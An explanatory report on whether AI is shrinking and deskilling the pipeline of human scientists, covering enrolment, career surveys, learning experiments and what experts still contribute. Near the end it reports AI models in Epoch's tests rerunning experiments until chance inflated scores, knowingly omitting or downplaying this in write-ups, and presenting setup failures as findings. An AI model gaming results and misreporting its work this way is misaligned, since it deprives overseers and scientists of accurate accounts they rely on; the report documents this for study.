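Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) cites National Student Clearinghouse data showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The figure covers all years of study. If the four year groups had been the same size and only the newest had shrunk, it would have had to lose nearly half its students, so some people already enrolled have probably changed subject too.

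Press coverage attributes the decline to AI and the shortage of entry-level jobs, and the timing is consistent with that. But a student who moves from computer science to physics or statistics may still become a scientist. The 27 percent fall in graduate computer science enrolment over two years looks more alarming. Many of these students are in master's programmes and come from abroad, so visa policy could account for much of the drop.

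PhD admissions are more direct evidence, provided that applications and offers are counted separately. If offers fall while applications hold steady, universities have fewer places, whereas a fall in applications first means that students are losing interest. Comparing fields would also help separate the effects of AI from those of the funding cuts. Biomedical students depend heavily on federal grants, while mathematics departments often support theirs through teaching, and AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. A fall in biomedical offers would therefore suggest that funding is the cause, and a fall in mathematics applications would suggest AI. The reduced and paused admissions that Ars Technica described in 2025 were responses to federal cuts.

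AI companies have been recruiting academics for much longer. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found a growing net flow of AI researchers from universities to industry, with highly cited researchers more likely to go. Citations to the work of those who moved rose at first but declined the longer they stayed. They may still have been making discoveries, because a company can keep its best results private.

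Professors' departures can also affect students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) found that after AI professors left universities between 2004 and 2018, students at those universities founded fewer AI start-ups. Start-ups are a poor measure of scientific judgment, but the result is consistent with Waldinger's finding that doctoral students suffered when eminent supervisors left. Gofman and Jin studied the departures of AI specialists, whose skills companies wanted because of AI's success. Mathematicians and biologists may not receive the same offers if AI lowers the market value of their skills.

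### How soon a loss would become visible

A fall in the supply of scientists would appear in the records in stages. The table gives approximate delays, assuming a PhD takes five or six years and careers progress at the pace in Hao's data.

| Record | When a loss would appear | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| PhD applications and offers | Within a year | Graduates applying because other jobs are scarce |
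| First jobs after the PhD | One or two years after graduation | Industry jobs that may or may not involve research |
| Authors and their roles on papers | One to three years after a team forms | People working on separate projects |
| Scientists who stop publishing | About three years after their last paper | Research that companies keep private |
| Doctorates awarded | Five or six years after entry falls | Students whose AI did the formative work |
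| First papers as project leader | Seven to nine years after a first paper | Earlier promotion of those who remain |
| Total papers published | Possibly never | AI doing more of the research |

Applications are the best early warning because they show what people do, not just what they say in surveys they intend to do. But the number of applications can stay the same while the strongest candidates leave and weaker ones replace them. Universities would see this loss of quality in their admissions records only if they also tracked applicants' earlier achievements.

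Departures take longer to confirm. Hao and colleagues count scientists as having left academia after three years without a paper, so someone whose last paper appears in 2026 would not count as gone until the end of 2029. Even then, the person might return. Among scientists who stopped publishing and later resumed, almost a quarter of the gaps lasted more than three years.

Leadership is the slowest measure to change, although it is the most closely tied to steering research. If fewer students had started PhDs in autumn 2026, the number of new doctorates would not fall until 2031 or 2032. Students who started then would normally publish their first papers around 2028 and lead projects between about 2035 and 2037. A funder that waited for a shortage of project leaders before acting would need most of another decade to train replacements.

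## Surveys of what young researchers intend to do

Surveys can show that people have changed their plans before they act on them, although some never do. Two surveys have asked junior researchers whether they still expect to stay in academia. One was of mathematicians in autumn 2026, during a series of AI successes in their field, and the other was of biomedical scientists in spring 2025, when the US government was cutting research funding.

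### Mathematicians in autumn 2026

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of PhD students and postdocs, 268 of whom replied between 17 September and 8 October. Three graduate students at MIT ran the survey because they thought famous professors with secure jobs were dominating the debate about AI in mathematics. About 85 percent of respondents were graduate students. Most were in the United States, and most worked in pure mathematics.

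Of those who answered the question, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over "the last couple of months". According to Romero, 9 percent said they had become more likely to stay. The question did not mention AI, but the previous one asked whether respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, so most of them probably had AI in mind. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans. Only 8 percent had decided to change course, while 56 percent were undecided.

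The 69.9 percent figure is the share of students whose chance of staying fell, whether from 90 to 85 percent or from 90 to 10 percent, so it doesn't measure how many will leave.

About 76 percent of respondents expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, and 7 percent expected it to make them easier to get. About 77 percent felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10 percent felt more motivated.

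Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in "proof digestion", the work that takes the mathematical community from knowing a proof is correct to deeply understanding it. This includes giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether respondents would still want a career in mathematics if this became the main creative task. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about the survey, more than half would rather leave. This answer is relevant to who would be willing to steer AI-driven mathematics, because steering it would require people who understand its results.

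These respondents do care about understanding. DeepTech reports that their most popular reasons for doing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, followed by solving problems. But some said they come to understand a result by struggling to prove it. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountains, which a person can cross safely without having "touched the rock walls of the valley". Another doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale, so some who rejected digestion may have been thinking about jobs rather than the work itself.

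Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the written comments, chosen at random, and the views in them differ widely. One respondent feared that a university administrator would rather give a professor $2,000 of AI use than pay $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Another thought it equally plausible that demand for mathematicians would rise, because "there need to be more of us to keep up with AI". A third was fairly relaxed about AI making the discoveries and wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

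Brandenberger and colleagues call their survey an "informal temperature check". They asked colleagues to forward it to their departments, and it also spread through word of mouth and conference group chats. Nobody knows how many people saw it, and those most worried about AI had the most reason to reply. Brandenberger and colleagues also warn that their own views may have influenced the questions and which groups they contacted.

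Almost all the replies came before 6 October, when OpenAI released its solutions to hundreds of open problems, and all came before an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Young mathematicians may be more pessimistic now. But the survey opened soon after the announcement of an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, so respondents may have been at an unusually low point. One respondent thought that many mathematicians were grieving and would feel better with time.

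### Biomedical scientists in spring 2025

When the US funding cuts began, Azoulay and colleagues were already studying how biomedical laboratories are managed. In March 2025 they sent a short survey about careers to a list they already had of 13,240 PhD students and postdocs in 2,466 laboratories. They had drawn up the list for another purpose, so they had not selected people who were unhappy about the cuts.

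The survey received 916 complete replies from 134 institutions, with a reported response rate of 8.3 percent. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career stage and in the share who had studied abroad, but 40 percent of respondents were women, compared with 31 percent of non-respondents. Unhappy people may also have been more likely to reply.

The survey asked how likely people were to stay in academia, how likely they were to stay in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having pursued a PhD. They answered each question twice, once for the present and once for how they had felt six months earlier. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* gives the results:

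| | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% | −22 |
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% | −21 |
| Satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% | −16 |

Agarwal reports in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that plans to stay in the United States fell more among foreign trainees, and most among Europeans. Those who go home may continue in research.

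The "before" figures depend on memory, and people who are upset about the present may remember the past as better than it was. If only 56 percent had expected to stay in academia six months earlier, the true fall would be 12 points instead of 22. The error could also go the other way, because people who have become disillusioned may believe they had doubts all along.

Azoulay and colleagues could partly check this because they had interviewed 262 of the respondents by phone before the end of 2024 and asked how satisfied they were with their PhD. They compared those answers with what the same people remembered in March and found no sign of bias. However, the interviewers had not asked about staying in academia or in the country, so the two largest changes in the table remain unchecked.

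Respondents were also reacting partly to policies that had not taken effect. Courts later blocked one of these, a cap on the overhead costs that the NIH pays to universities. Some respondents may have changed their minds again since then, which a one-time survey cannot detect.

### Separating AI from the funding cuts

The 69.9 percent and 22 points measure different things, so they don't show that AI discourages young scientists three times as much as funding cuts do. The mathematicians said whether their chance of staying had fallen at all, while the biomedical scientists said whether they were still likely to stay. If every student's chance of staying fell from 90 to 80 percent, all of them would report in the mathematics survey that they had become less likely to stay. The biomedical survey would probably show no change, because they would all still call themselves likely to stay.

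The timing gives some evidence about each cause. In the six months before March 2025, AI could do little research by itself, while federal policy changed abruptly. The biomedical survey is therefore good evidence that funding and immigration problems can change many people's plans even without AI. The mathematicians were describing a couple of months in the summer of 2026, well over a year after the cuts began. AI advanced rapidly in their field during those months and is the more likely reason they changed their minds, although the earlier cuts may have made some of them more willing to give up.

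Respondents' worries about AI and funding also overlap. DeepTech reports that nearly 70 percent of the mathematicians worried about money for basic research moving to private AI laboratories. Others feared that universities would use AI to justify hiring fewer professors. A student who leaves because of such worries is responding to both AI and funding, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people whether they would stay if funding recovered but AI kept improving, and whether they would stay if AI stopped improving but funding did not recover.

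Respondents also tend to express concern about whatever a survey asks about. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 89.3 percent of early-career astrobiologists said that delayed or cancelled government funding was affecting their future careers. Asked whether they planned to stay in academia, more than half answered "no" or "not sure". The question about future careers named funding as a possible cause but not AI, whereas the mathematics survey asked mainly about AI.

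### Other students

A much larger survey found no general turn away from academia in 2025. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) presents *Nature*'s survey of 3,785 PhD students worldwide. Academia was the first choice of 52 percent, up from 48 percent in 2022. Compared with when they started their PhD, 37 percent were more likely to pursue an academic research career and 34 percent were less likely.

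Students who preferred another sector most often cited the funding climate, competition for jobs, and pay as reasons. In the United States, 66 percent of this group cited the funding climate, compared with 33 percent in China. American students were three times as likely as students worldwide to name the political landscape as a main concern. National policy probably explains these differences, because AI tools were spreading in many countries at once.

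By then, 45 percent of the American PhD students were using AI for their research at least once a week. Students could therefore use AI regularly and still want an academic career, at least before AI could solve the kind of problem a student might spend years on. *Nature*'s survey preceded the mathematical results of 2026 and cannot show how students in other fields would react to similar advances in their own.

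Undergraduates can change subjects more easily because they have invested less in one. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation asked 3,801 US college students about AI and their choice of degree. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that 47 percent had seriously considered changing their major because of AI, and 16 percent had done so. Seventy percent of technology students had considered a change, compared with 34 percent of natural science students, who tied with health care students for the lowest share.

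The natural sciences might therefore gain students who are leaving technology, which would fit the recent fall in computer science enrolment. But these students were thinking about the job market in general. Few undergraduates go on to a PhD, and those who want to become scientists may worry about AI for different reasons from those planning to work in business.

### How many of those who plan to leave actually go

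Many PhD students lose interest in academia even without pressure from AI. BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia* describes research by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann, who found that students' preferences and priorities changed during the degree, and that the scarcity of faculty jobs was not the main reason they lost interest. If that still holds, the mathematicians' dislike of proof digestion may be a more serious warning than their fears about tenure. AI could drive people out by making the work less appealing, even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

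Researchers have to follow the same people for years to find out how well intentions predict departures. In *Matching or Clashing*, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) did this with 469 scientists in the German state of Thuringia. Around the start of 2020, the scientists said whether they intended to take a job in a private company, how likely they thought they were to do so, and how often they looked at vacancies. The researchers combined the answers into one score and divided the scientists into those above and below the average. In June 2023, they searched LinkedIn and other websites to see where each scientist worked.

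By then, 54 of the 469 had moved to industry. The correlations that Dreier and colleagues publish imply roughly the following split:

| Intention to move to industry | Scientists | Moved within three and a half years | Share who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | 204 | 45 | 22% |
| Below average | 265 | 9 | 3% |

Intentions were a good guide to who would leave, since about five in six of those who moved to industry had above-average scores. But nearly four in five of the scientists with above-average scores had not moved to industry, so intentions did not reliably predict how many would leave. Some of these scientists had only a mild interest in moving, and others may have taken government jobs, which the study did not count as industry.

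Job offers made less difference than intentions. Among scientists with above-average scores, about 25 percent of those who already had an industry offer moved, compared with about 21 percent of those without one. After adjusting for other differences between the scientists, Dreier and colleagues found that people with an offer but little wish to leave were the least likely to go. AI companies may therefore have limited success recruiting academics who want to stay. A technology that makes scientists want to leave could harm universities more than a company that offers them higher pay.

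The German results allow a rough estimate of how many more trainees in the biomedical survey might move to industry. Scientists with above-average scores were about 19 percentage points more likely to move than the rest. If the same difference applied to the 22 in every 100 American trainees who no longer expected to stay in academia, about four more of them would move to industry within three and a half years than otherwise. The true number may well be higher, because about half of the German scientists had permanent jobs and some were professors, whereas American PhD students and postdocs have temporary posts and have to move eventually.

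The estimate cannot be applied to the mathematicians, because nobody knows how much their chances of staying fell. It also does not cover people who decide against starting a PhD.

Even after the fall, 44 percent of biomedical trainees still expected to stay in academia. They probably far outnumbered the tenure-track jobs available to them, so the damage would depend mainly on who left. One mathematician predicted that the field would not suffer a significant brain drain even if AI solved every concrete problem, but would attract "a different crowd". Those people might be better at explaining and judging results, or they might not include the people who would have become the best scientists. Neither survey measured respondents' ability, so neither shows which is more likely.

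## Experiments on whether people still learn when AI does the work

Experiments can show whether people who use AI are still learning, by testing them without it.

People can produce better work with AI without learning anything, so Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, count something as learned only if a person can later explain, adapt or apply it with less help. Deskilling shows up when an experienced person does worse alone than before. A novice's failure to acquire a skill is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare against, so researchers have to compare the novice with others who learned without AI.

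*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the experiments and finds that AI reliably improves the work people do with it, while its effect on their ability to work without it ranges from clearly negative to clearly positive. Fan suspects, in line with the idea of "productive struggle", that the effect depends on whether the person or the AI does the recalling, checking and correcting.

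### A chatbot that answers and a chatbot that tutors

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that offered hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. They later took an exam without AI. Fan gives the results relative to the students who never had it:

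| Group | Practice problems | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot built to tutor | 127% better | No detectable loss |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning far more than usual. Students seem to have used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The tutoring version largely prevented the harm, but its users' large gains on the practice problems did not carry over to the exam.

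### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Professionals can miss out on learning too. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could ask a chat assistant to write the full solution, and the rest had only the instructions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

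The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the 27-point quiz, 4.15 points lower than the group without AI (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 percent gap, although 4.15 points is about 15 percent of the total. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, but their group still learned more. The gap in scores was widest on finding errors, probably because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them alone.

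Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
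| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, roughly the same as people who worked without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Asking for an explanation of finished code took less than five minutes longer than pasting it in. But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or better programmers. Anthropic, which supported the research, also cautions that a quiz taken straight after the task may not predict long-term skill.

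Larger trials that Fan reviews show a similar pattern. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Those who had used it to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants again chose how to use AI. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that design matters, because students were randomly assigned to chatbots.

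### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling is an observational study, not an experiment. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel, then used it on some days and not on others. The study covers 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 earlier colonoscopies, and 1,443 examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

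The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, but the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not rule out other changes at the clinics. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a difference.

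A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards, with no significant differences. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Their share afterwards was 36.3 percent, but they were seeing different patients by then, and after adjustment they were no better than before AI.

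The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues tested the Norwegian doctors after removing AI, so the Polish decline may have been a temporary habit of looking less carefully. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. If skill returns this easily, senior scientists who rely on AI could recover their judgment when they needed it. Neither study shows what happens to people who have AI from the beginning, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

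### Why some AI tutors work

AI might make up for lost practice by teaching. The most encouraging large trial of 2026 was in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the organisation Fab AI, reports on 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Google's AI tutor in about half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Their students' test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests.

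*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in a two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor that withheld answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as earlier studies would predict for the same site without AI. Nearly everyone tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

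Both tutors were designed to guide students instead of solving problems for them, so this cannot explain the difference. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson around the tutor, had students work with it in pairs and then led a class discussion. In Tennessee, students had to practice but could choose whether to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a "keen, engaged student" but that most students did not use it that way. The comparison groups also differed, because many Tennessee students without the AI tutor used other mathematics software. Eight weeks may also be too short for the novelty to wear off.

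In other successful trials, someone also planned how students would use the AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 British pupils in which expert tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them. Oreopoulos and Low report that these pupils did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. They also describe a Harvard experiment in which undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test given immediately afterwards. A PhD student usually has to plan this alone, unless the supervisor takes on the role that teachers played in Sierra Leone.

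In Sierra Leone, students who were already strong in mathematics gained most. If that holds in universities, AI could help the most capable junior researchers learn faster while doing little for the rest.

### From weeks of practice to years of training

None of these trials followed doctoral students or working scientists. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) warns that junior researchers may lose skills, but the experiment it cites is Shen and Tamkin's test of programmers.

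There are good reasons to expect PhD students to learn more than the people in these trials. They chose their subject, care about it more than a paid participant cares about Trio, and have years to return to what they did not understand the first time. They also have to defend their work to examiners and colleagues. A student who learns little from an afternoon of coding may learn the material properly a month later, when the program fails.

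But small losses could also build up, because later learning depends on earlier learning. Fan describes a trial of 120 people in which those who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Records from real users suggest similar losses over longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that FutureEd discusses, draws on 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. Fan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their unsupervised results improved while their supervised test results declined. In competitive programming, where contests regularly measure skill, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found smaller gains among people who used AI to replace their own practice, but not among those who used it to complement their practice. These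 records cannot prove that AI was the cause.

Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment spent several minutes working out how to phrase a question to the chat assistant. Today's agents also leave people less to do than that assistant did, so Shen and Tamkin expect them to cause a larger loss of learning. The spread of AI writing in dissertations suggests that many PhD students are already delegating such work to AI.

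These results are hard to apply to science mainly because the tests didn't measure scientific judgment. A quiz can show whether someone understands a concept, but scientific judgment includes noticing that a result looks too clean, or that a published procedure works only with an unwritten adjustment. Feedback is also slower in science. A programmer learns within seconds that code has failed, while a scientist who chooses a poor question may not find out for years. Scientists therefore have far fewer chances to learn from such mistakes, and losing some of those chances to AI could matter more.

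A trial long enough to measure this would be hard to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even though the sessions lasted only about an hour.

### Which skills can scientists afford to lose?

Science does not always suffer when scientists lose a skill. Few people mind that scientists no longer do long calculations by hand, and Shen and Tamkin note that accounting software freed professionals from raw calculation to work on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They left code-writing out of their quiz, partly because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error with AI or a web search. On this view, science will not need some of the skills that junior researchers now fail to learn.

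Fan replies that earlier machines took over simpler mental work, and schools responded by teaching the harder work that remained. Students now hand over much of the harder work as well. In a study of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the kinds of thinking they delegated most were creating and analysing. This differs from what happened with the calculator, but it does not settle which skills people still need. "Creating" can include drafting a routine email, and some difficult skills may also turn out to be dispensable. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a model that was trained on unpublished failed experiments and chose the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. That task had seemed to require a chemist's judgment before the failures were collected.

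Hand calculation was safe to give up because a calculator is almost never wrong, the user knows exactly what to ask it, and a rough estimate catches most typing errors. Checking a proof line by line is also becoming safe to give up, now that a computer can do it. Deciding whether a strange measurement is a discovery or an equipment fault is different, because there may be no quick way to check. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern that was impossible under the accepted theory of crystals. Many experts rejected the finding for years, but it won a Nobel Prize in 2011. Pursuing the anomaly took human judgment, though the case also shows that expertise can lead people to dismiss one.

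Experiments could identify the skills that steering requires. Researchers could give people AI-generated research containing known errors, along with all the tools they would normally have, including other AI systems. If people who had never learned a skill caught as many errors and chose follow-up experiments as well as those who had, scientists could safely stop learning it. Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured skills that should help people supervise AI, but did not test supervision itself. The skills required would change as AI gets better at finding its own mistakes.

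A skill that fails this test of usefulness may still be worth teaching if it helps people learn another one. The programmers who worked without AI seem to have become better at finding errors because they wrote the code themselves and it broke. A laboratory that stopped teaching students to write analysis code would have to give them another way to practise working out why an analysis has failed.

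## What human experts still contribute when AI does the research

Scientists can safely lose a skill if AI-driven research goes just as well without it. That depends on how much people are still needed to direct the research, which includes choosing questions, noticing errors, interpreting results and deciding what to act on. In most sciences, somebody also has to do physical work to find out whether an idea is right.

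Much of junior researchers' work today involves none of these things. Nature's *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* draws on interviews with more than four dozen researchers who use AI. Many said AI was already reducing demand for people who write code or do basic data analysis, often graduate students and postdocs. Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at MIT, said that some basic roles in computer modelling were already becoming obsolete because AI does the work "much better than entry-level scientists". Experimenters and senior project leaders seemed safer, though some experts warned that AI was moving into higher-level thinking too. These are impressions from people who had already adopted AI, not counts of jobs. If they are right, scientists who work at a computer must start in the jobs most at risk to reach the safer ones.

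### Choosing questions

People still pose most of the questions that AI answers. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched his team's unpublished result, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Starting with that hypothesis would have saved the team years. But Penadés supplied the question, and only his team's laboratory work showed which hypothesis was right.

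AI may already rival experts at picking which ideas to test. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The sample is tiny, so the result could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs worked, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30 percent of the time by chance. Google DeepMind also chose which example to publish.

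It can be hard to tell afterwards how much people guided an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested.

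Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If Mestre is right about the guidance, some of the expertise behind the discovery was human. Google DeepMind suggests that scientists publish short records of the prompts and outputs behind an important finding. Such records would make disputes like this one easier to settle.

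The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models can plan research without such guidance, as part of a wider trial on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

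*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of testing in November. Again, none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than October's leaders, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

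The zero pass rate overstates AI's limits. Epoch had already removed a chart-making task from the trial because an earlier Claude model could usually do it acceptably in one try. If a trial drops each task that AI masters, AI will always appear unable to do the job.

### Noticing errors

AI can catch many of its own mistakes in mathematics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a system that writes proofs with another that checks them and reports any flaws back to the first. In February 2026, it solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week. Mistakes in other fields can be harder to find. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report, and that catching it may take deep expertise.

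AI systems have also presented their failures as successes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no gain.

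Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their recorded reasoning shows they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so Epoch's researchers had to check everything.

The test used a single human paper, and both models had successors by the time Epoch published the results. Epoch could not repeat the test fairly because the successors had probably been trained on the paper, but even the successors fell short of the human method. Asking a model to review its own work may not help much, because in Epoch's November trial, models ranked their own output above better work by people.

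Scientists who caught such errors tended to know the subject well. *The Last Astronomers*, a feature in *Science* (Sokol, 2026), describes two examples from the spring. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used Claude to produce a publishable paper in two weeks that he said would normally have taken a year, but he had to catch many fabrications. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Both failed. Claude then wrote a paper that looked impressive, but as Garraffo read it, she realised that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way.

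Garraffo had worked on alternative theories of gravity early in her career. An essay from Boston University argues that people cannot guarantee the quality of AI's work in a field where they lack training. That claim is too strong when a computer or an experiment can check the work, but a newcomer would have had little chance of noticing that Garraffo's paper was flawed.

### Interpreting results

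In mathematics, AI has made it possible to know that a result is true without understanding why. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code in the Lean language, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

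Nobody could have read the proof by then, since reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so people still had to check that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. That takes some expertise, but far less than following the argument. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

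A proof less than a hundredth as long is a step towards one that people can follow, but mathematicians still have to work out which ideas made it work and where else they might apply. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide what to pursue next. AI may learn to do that work too, and mathematicians would then do it by choice rather than because progress required it.

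In experimental work, a wrong interpretation can do more damage because no program will reject it. In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their output length so tightly that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have first suspected that the set-up caused the failures.

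### Physical work

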